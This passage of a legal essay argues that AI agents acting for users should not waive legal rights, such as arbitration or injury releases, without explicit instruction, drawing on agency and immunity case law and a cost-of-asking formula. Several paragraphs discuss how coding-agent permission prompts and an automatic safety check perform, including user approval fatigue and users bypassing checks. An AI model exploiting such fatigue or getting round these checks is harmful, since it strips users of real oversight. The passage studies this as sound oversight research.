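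In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), Justice Amy Coney Barrett used an everyday instruction to defend the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to find that Congress gave an agency sweeping power in vague words. In her example, a parent hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the kids have fun, and the babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. Barrett thought a parent who wanted this would have said so more clearly, though context could change that, for example if the parent had left tickets on the counter. Tobia, Walters and Slocum (2024), in *Major Questions, Common Sense?*, call the doctrine "a canon in search of legitimization" and examine whether it reflects how ordinary people understand language. Whether or not it does, the babysitter is a better model for an AI agent than for a federal agency, because the AI agent takes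 short instructions from one person.

The slides *Delegating to Machines* come closest to the proposed rule. They raise the question of whether a human should always be required for some acts, including waiving legal rights, accepting an arbitration clause and consenting to tracking.

### Why silence should not be enough

A user can usually return the wrong shoes, but a release normally ends a claim for good. He may also never find out what he lost, since the agent reports that the refund has arrived and the task looks finished. A human agent must make a reasonable effort to tell the principal important facts. *Governing AI Agents* points out that this duty is hard to apply to software, because nobody has settled how to determine what an AI agent "knows" or "should know". Even a perfect report would come too late to save the claim if the agent sent it after signing the release.

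*When Should Users Check?* (Weitekamp, 2025) supports checking earlier. In its experiment, 48 people monitored AI agents and repaired their mistakes. When the agents paused for confirmation at chosen points during a task, people finished 13.54% faster than when they could check only at the end, and 81% preferred the pauses. Without the pauses, an early error could spoil all the later steps and force a restart. Someone who has signed a release often cannot start over as these participants could.

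The user's silence is also poor evidence that he agreed. In a teaching example from Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), Paul hires Adam to buy first-edition gaming books. The seller, who bullied Paul in junior high school, adds a clause sending any claims about the bullying to arbitration. Adam has authority to sign an ordinary purchase agreement but not this one, because no reasonable person would think that an order for books covered such claims. The casebook gives the same answer if Adam is Paul's tax and estate lawyer, a variation it takes from *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina, Inc.* (2018). In that case, such a lawyer had signed an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form, and the court held that he lacked the authority.

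Under existing agency law, therefore, a general instruction does not give an agent permission to accept everything the other side puts in the contract. The proposed rule is stricter, because it would also stop an agent from waiving a right when it had fairly good reasons to think the principal would agree.

People accept terms unread when they shop for themselves, which is a good argument for letting an agent do the same with standard terms on a small purchase. The argument is weaker for unusual terms. People skip the terms largely because reading them takes longer than the purchase is worth, whereas an agent can read them in seconds and find the unusual ones.

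### Unavoidable terms, unread questions and outsiders

Taken literally, the rule would prevent many agents from doing their tasks. If every airline on a route required passengers to agree to arbitration, an agent told only to book a flight could not book one. Agency law avoids this problem by giving agents the authority to do whatever is "necessary or incidental" to the task.

Courts have had to find the limit of that principle in nursing-home cases. In *Harrod v. Country Oaks Partners, LLC* (2024), an agent with power to make health care decisions had signed two contracts. The first admitted the patient to a nursing facility. The second, which was optional and did not affect admission or care, sent disputes to arbitration. The California Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice Jenkins, held that signing the second contract was not a health care decision, so the agent had no authority to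 do it. In *Dickerson v. Longoria*, the Court of Appeals of Maryland had also refused to bind a patient to arbitration, because nothing in the record gave his agent authority to waive access to the courts and a jury.

According to an Arkansas court opinion, most state courts that have considered separate, optional agreements of this kind agree with California. The court also rejected an attempt to avoid the distinction by describing the agent's role in the admission more abstractly. An AI agent could make the same mistake by rephrasing "book a flight" as "deal with the airline for me", which sounds much broader.

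These cases suggest an exception for waivers that the user cannot avoid without giving up the task. But companies could exploit a broad exception by putting every waiver they wanted into a mandatory form, as the blender manufacturer did with its release. A safer exception would cover only unavoidable terms about the transaction itself, such as an arbitration clause for disputes about a ticket. It would not cover the clause about Paul's childhood, even if the seller insisted on it.

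A rule that made agents ask more often would make people's answers less reliable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study, without telling them which behavior it was measuring, and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers rejected it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

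The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that interrupts users less. But the decline within sessions is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit. People who stop reading warnings about dangerous commands are unlikely to read a question about class actions carefully.

In the same data, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented but only 3% of individual requests. An agent that listed the important waivers in its plan for a task might therefore get a more considered answer than one that stopped to ask at every checkbox. Anthropic's automatic check, which looks for irreversible, destructive or outward-facing actions, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study. A similar check could pick out the few waivers worth asking about, though Anthropic tested its check on computer commands, not contracts.

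The rule also affects outsiders, such as a company that sells to an AI agent and wants to know that the sale will hold. The legal question, according to Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent*, is when a principal's earlier delegation and the agent's later conduct together amount to sufficient assent to the terms. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* explains that under European law, an agent's acceptance binds the principal only within the authority granted, unless apparent authority extends it. If users could cancel any term they had not expressly approved, companies would have good reason to refuse to deal with agents.

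The proposed rule avoids most of this problem because it applies before the agent signs. If the agent declines a company's terms, the company loses a sale, but it has not relied on a promise that later turns out to be unenforceable. Asking the user may even help the company. *Delegating to Machines* describes human confirmation as "legal evidence", since it leaves a record that the company reasonably relied on the agent's authority.

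### What carries over from immunity law

The usual reasons for protecting governments from suit give little support to requiring explicit instruction before an AI agent waives a person's right. An individual has no public treasury to protect, and settling a claim often brings him money. In a suit over a blender, no judge is interfering with an elected legislature's policies, and no state's dignity is at stake. Immunity also leaves injured people without a remedy, whereas a rule that stops an agent from signing away an injury claim without explicit instruction keeps the remedy available. Someone who thinks courts are too generous to governments can therefore consistently support the rule.

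The argument about who should decide applies better to AI agents. Strict construction is justified only if there is a reason to prefer reading a waiver too narrowly over reading it too broadly, and in immunity cases that reason is often missing. An AI agent usually has such a reason, because the user can still tell it to go ahead if it wrongly declines to waive a right, but may be unable to undo a waiver it wrongly signs.

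A court cannot stop in the middle of a case to ask Congress what it meant, so it has to rule for the government when a statute is unclear. A clear-statement rule is at best a slow way to get an answer from the legislature. An agent that can reach its user can get an answer by sending a message, so it should ask when an instruction is unclear.

An agent's ability to ask also removes much of the unfairness that Brennan and Stevens complained of. A person typing a request is even less likely than Congress to know that special clarity is required, but if he leaves something out and the agent asks him about it, he loses only a little time.

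The ban on using legislative history should not carry over to AI agents. One reason for the ban is that members of Congress vote on a text, not a committee report. But an AI agent has one principal, and under the Restatement an agent must follow any meaning it knows the principal intended. If a user mentioned last week that he had called a lawyer about his hand, the agent should consider that when it reads a short instruction today.

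### Four versions of the rule

An agent could refuse every waiver, ask before each one, ask only when enough is at stake, or follow instructions the user gave in advance.

Refusing every waiver protects rights best and is easy to test, but it blocks good settlements along with bad ones. The user must then sign any waiver personally. Anthropic's coding agent treats a few acts this way, such as sending secret data outside the user's systems. Its automatic check is designed never to approve them, so the user must turn the check off or run the command personally. A ban makes sense for an act that people rarely want an agent to do, which may describe confessing judgment but not accepting a website's terms.

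Asking before each waiver leaves the decision with the user, but it interrupts them and delays the task. The delay may be smaller than it seems. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that lack some information and share one busy human. An agent can keep working while its question waits, so an agent with other work to do may do better to ask early. For example, an agent booking a trip could ask at the start whether the user would accept arbitration, then compare fares until the answer came.

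Sometimes the user will not answer in time. The law recognizes what *Law at the Speed of AI* calls agency of necessity, which arises in narrow circumstances without the principal's consent. It might excuse an agent that signed a hospital form for someone unconscious. A refund offer that expires at midnight is a much weaker excuse, and companies could easily invent such deadlines if agents would waive rights to meet them.

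An agent that asks only when the user's possible loss exceeds a threshold will ask fewer questions, but it has to estimate that loss. The next example shows how much depends on the estimate.

Standing instructions let users decide in advance, when they are under less pressure. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) compares an AI agent to a bank, which requires explicit authorization for particular transactions, and recommends that users grant clearly defined authority from the outset. A user might write, "Accept arbitration for purchases under $500, but never release a claim for an injury." This instruction would satisfy the proposed rule because it identifies the right and when the agent may waive it.

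An agent could also search its records for an answer before it bothers the user. In the model by Wang and colleagues, *p* is the chance that the records contain the answer, and *α* is the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

*pα*(1 − *α*)^*k* / [1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)^*k*].

If *p* is 50% and *α* is 60%, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 17% and the third 8%, so the agent should soon give up and ask. In this model, whatever the agent finds is correct. That is a reasonable assumption for a delivery date in an old order, but less so for consent. Someone who has clicked through ten arbitration clauses may never have noticed any of them, so the agent would be wrong to treat those clicks as a standing instruction.

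Standing instructions can also become too broad. Anthropic found that 62% of its coding agent's users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. It also matters who writes the defaults. *Governing AI Agents* observes that the most advanced agents come from private companies and do not by default show their users the "single-minded loyalty" that the law expects of human agents. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law lacks adequate tools for the "shadow principals" behind AI agents and should adapt to them. If a shopping company supplied the agent with a preset instruction to accept all terms, the company would in effect have given explicit consent on the user's behalf.

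### A flight and a refund

The threshold version needs a formula. A simple one is that the agent should proceed without asking only if

chance of disapproval × loss if the user disapproves < cost of asking.

Suppose a traveler asks her AI agent to book a $400 flight, and the airline sells tickets only to customers who agree to arbitrate disputes. The flight arrives a day late, and a bag falls on her shoulder during the landing. She asks the agent to get her fare back. The airline offers to refund the $400 in exchange for a release of every claim arising from the trip.

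These figures are illustrative. Asking costs her $2 in time and annoyance. One trip in a thousand leads to a serious dispute, and in that dispute a court would be worth $500 more to her than an arbitrator, so the clause costs her 50 cents on average. Her injury claim is worth $8,400, allowing for the chance that she would lose the case. If she signs the release against her wishes, she is $8,000 worse off after the refund.

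| Decision | Chance she would disapprove | Loss if she does | Expected loss | Result at a $2 cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept arbitration with the ticket | 50% | $0.50 | $0.25 | Proceed |
| Sign the release, knowing of the injury | 60% | $8,000 | $4,800 | Ask |
| Sign the release, not knowing of the injury | 0.2% | $8,000 | $16 | Ask |

The strict rule would also require the agent to ask about the ticket, which would cost the traveler $2 to avoid an expected loss of 25 cents. If she instead gives a standing instruction that covers twenty flights, the question costs her 10 cents a flight, which is less than the 25 cents she would expect to lose on each flight if the agent never asked.

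If the agent knows about her shoulder, the release is an easy case, because the agent would have to be more than 99.97% sure that she would approve before it could sign without asking. The case in the last row is harder, because she may have told the agent only about the delay. The 0.2% figure is based on the assumption that one in 500 travelers who seek a refund has an injury claim like hers and would refuse to give it up. The agent would have to guess whether she is one of them, but she could answer immediately if asked.

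The formula also assumes that she reads the question. If she were only as attentive as Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, asking would prevent about $2.18 of the $16 expected loss, barely more than asking costs. After many requests the testers caught only 5%, and at that rate asking would prevent only 80 cents of the loss. The agent should therefore ask "Were you hurt on this trip?", which is easy to answer and hard to misunderstand, rather than "Do you accept the airline's terms?", which invites a reflexive yes. If the agent knows of no injury, it should not refuse the terms outright, since she would give up a $400 refund to avoid an expected loss of $16.

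The threshold's weakness is that a small change in the agent's guess reverses the result. If the agent put the chance of an injury claim at one in 10,000, the expected loss would be 80 cents and it would sign. Across a million such refunds, skipping the question would save travelers $2 million worth of time and cost a hundred injured people $8,000 each, or $800,000 in total. Under the formula, that trade is worthwhile, but those hundred people would have little reason to agree. Requiring the agent to ask before releasing any injury claim would protect them, whatever it guessed. The formula could still decide smaller matters, such as arbitration clauses and cookies, where even a bad guess does each person little harm.

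### "Do whatever it takes to get my refund"

Suppose the traveler had given only that instruction. Because the Supreme Court does not require magic words, she could have authorized a release without mentioning one. Under *Lane*, though, the agent would look for a plausible reading that leaves her injury claim intact. People usually say "whatever it takes" about effort, so the obvious reading is that the agent should fill in every form, call again and complain to a manager if it has to. The phrase is sweeping, but so was "any recipient" in *Atascadero*, and its breadth did not show that Congress had thought about the states' immunity.

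The airline could answer that the Court also finds a clear statement when a statute doesn't mention immunity but keeping the immunity would defeat the suits that Congress authorized. Similarly, it could argue that if it will pay only in exchange for a full release, keeping the injury claim defeats the instruction. This is a fair argument, but it would let the airline decide what she had authorized by choosing what to demand. Her instruction is also still useful without the release, since the agent can press for the refund in other ways.

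It does authorize a smaller waiver. Once the airline has refunded the fare, she can't reasonably expect to claim the same $400 again, so the agent could sign a release limited to the ticket price. Strict construction would limit the waiver to that amount, as it limited the waiver in *Cooper* to financial losses.

She could give a clear enough instruction without any legal terms, such as "Take the $400 even if I can never go after them for my shoulder." She could also split the instruction between two messages, as Congress split the waiver between two provisions of the statute in *Kirtz*. If she had explained in her saved preferences that "whatever it takes" includes giving up claims for injuries, the short instruction would be enough.

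The case is harder when the context points toward the release but she has never addressed it. She might have told the agent a week earlier that her shoulder felt fine and that she hated lawsuits. A human agent who signed on that basis might well have had actual authority, because under the Restatement that depends on what the agent reasonably believed. The AI agent would still have to ask under the proposed rule, because her shoulder may feel fine after a week but not after a month.
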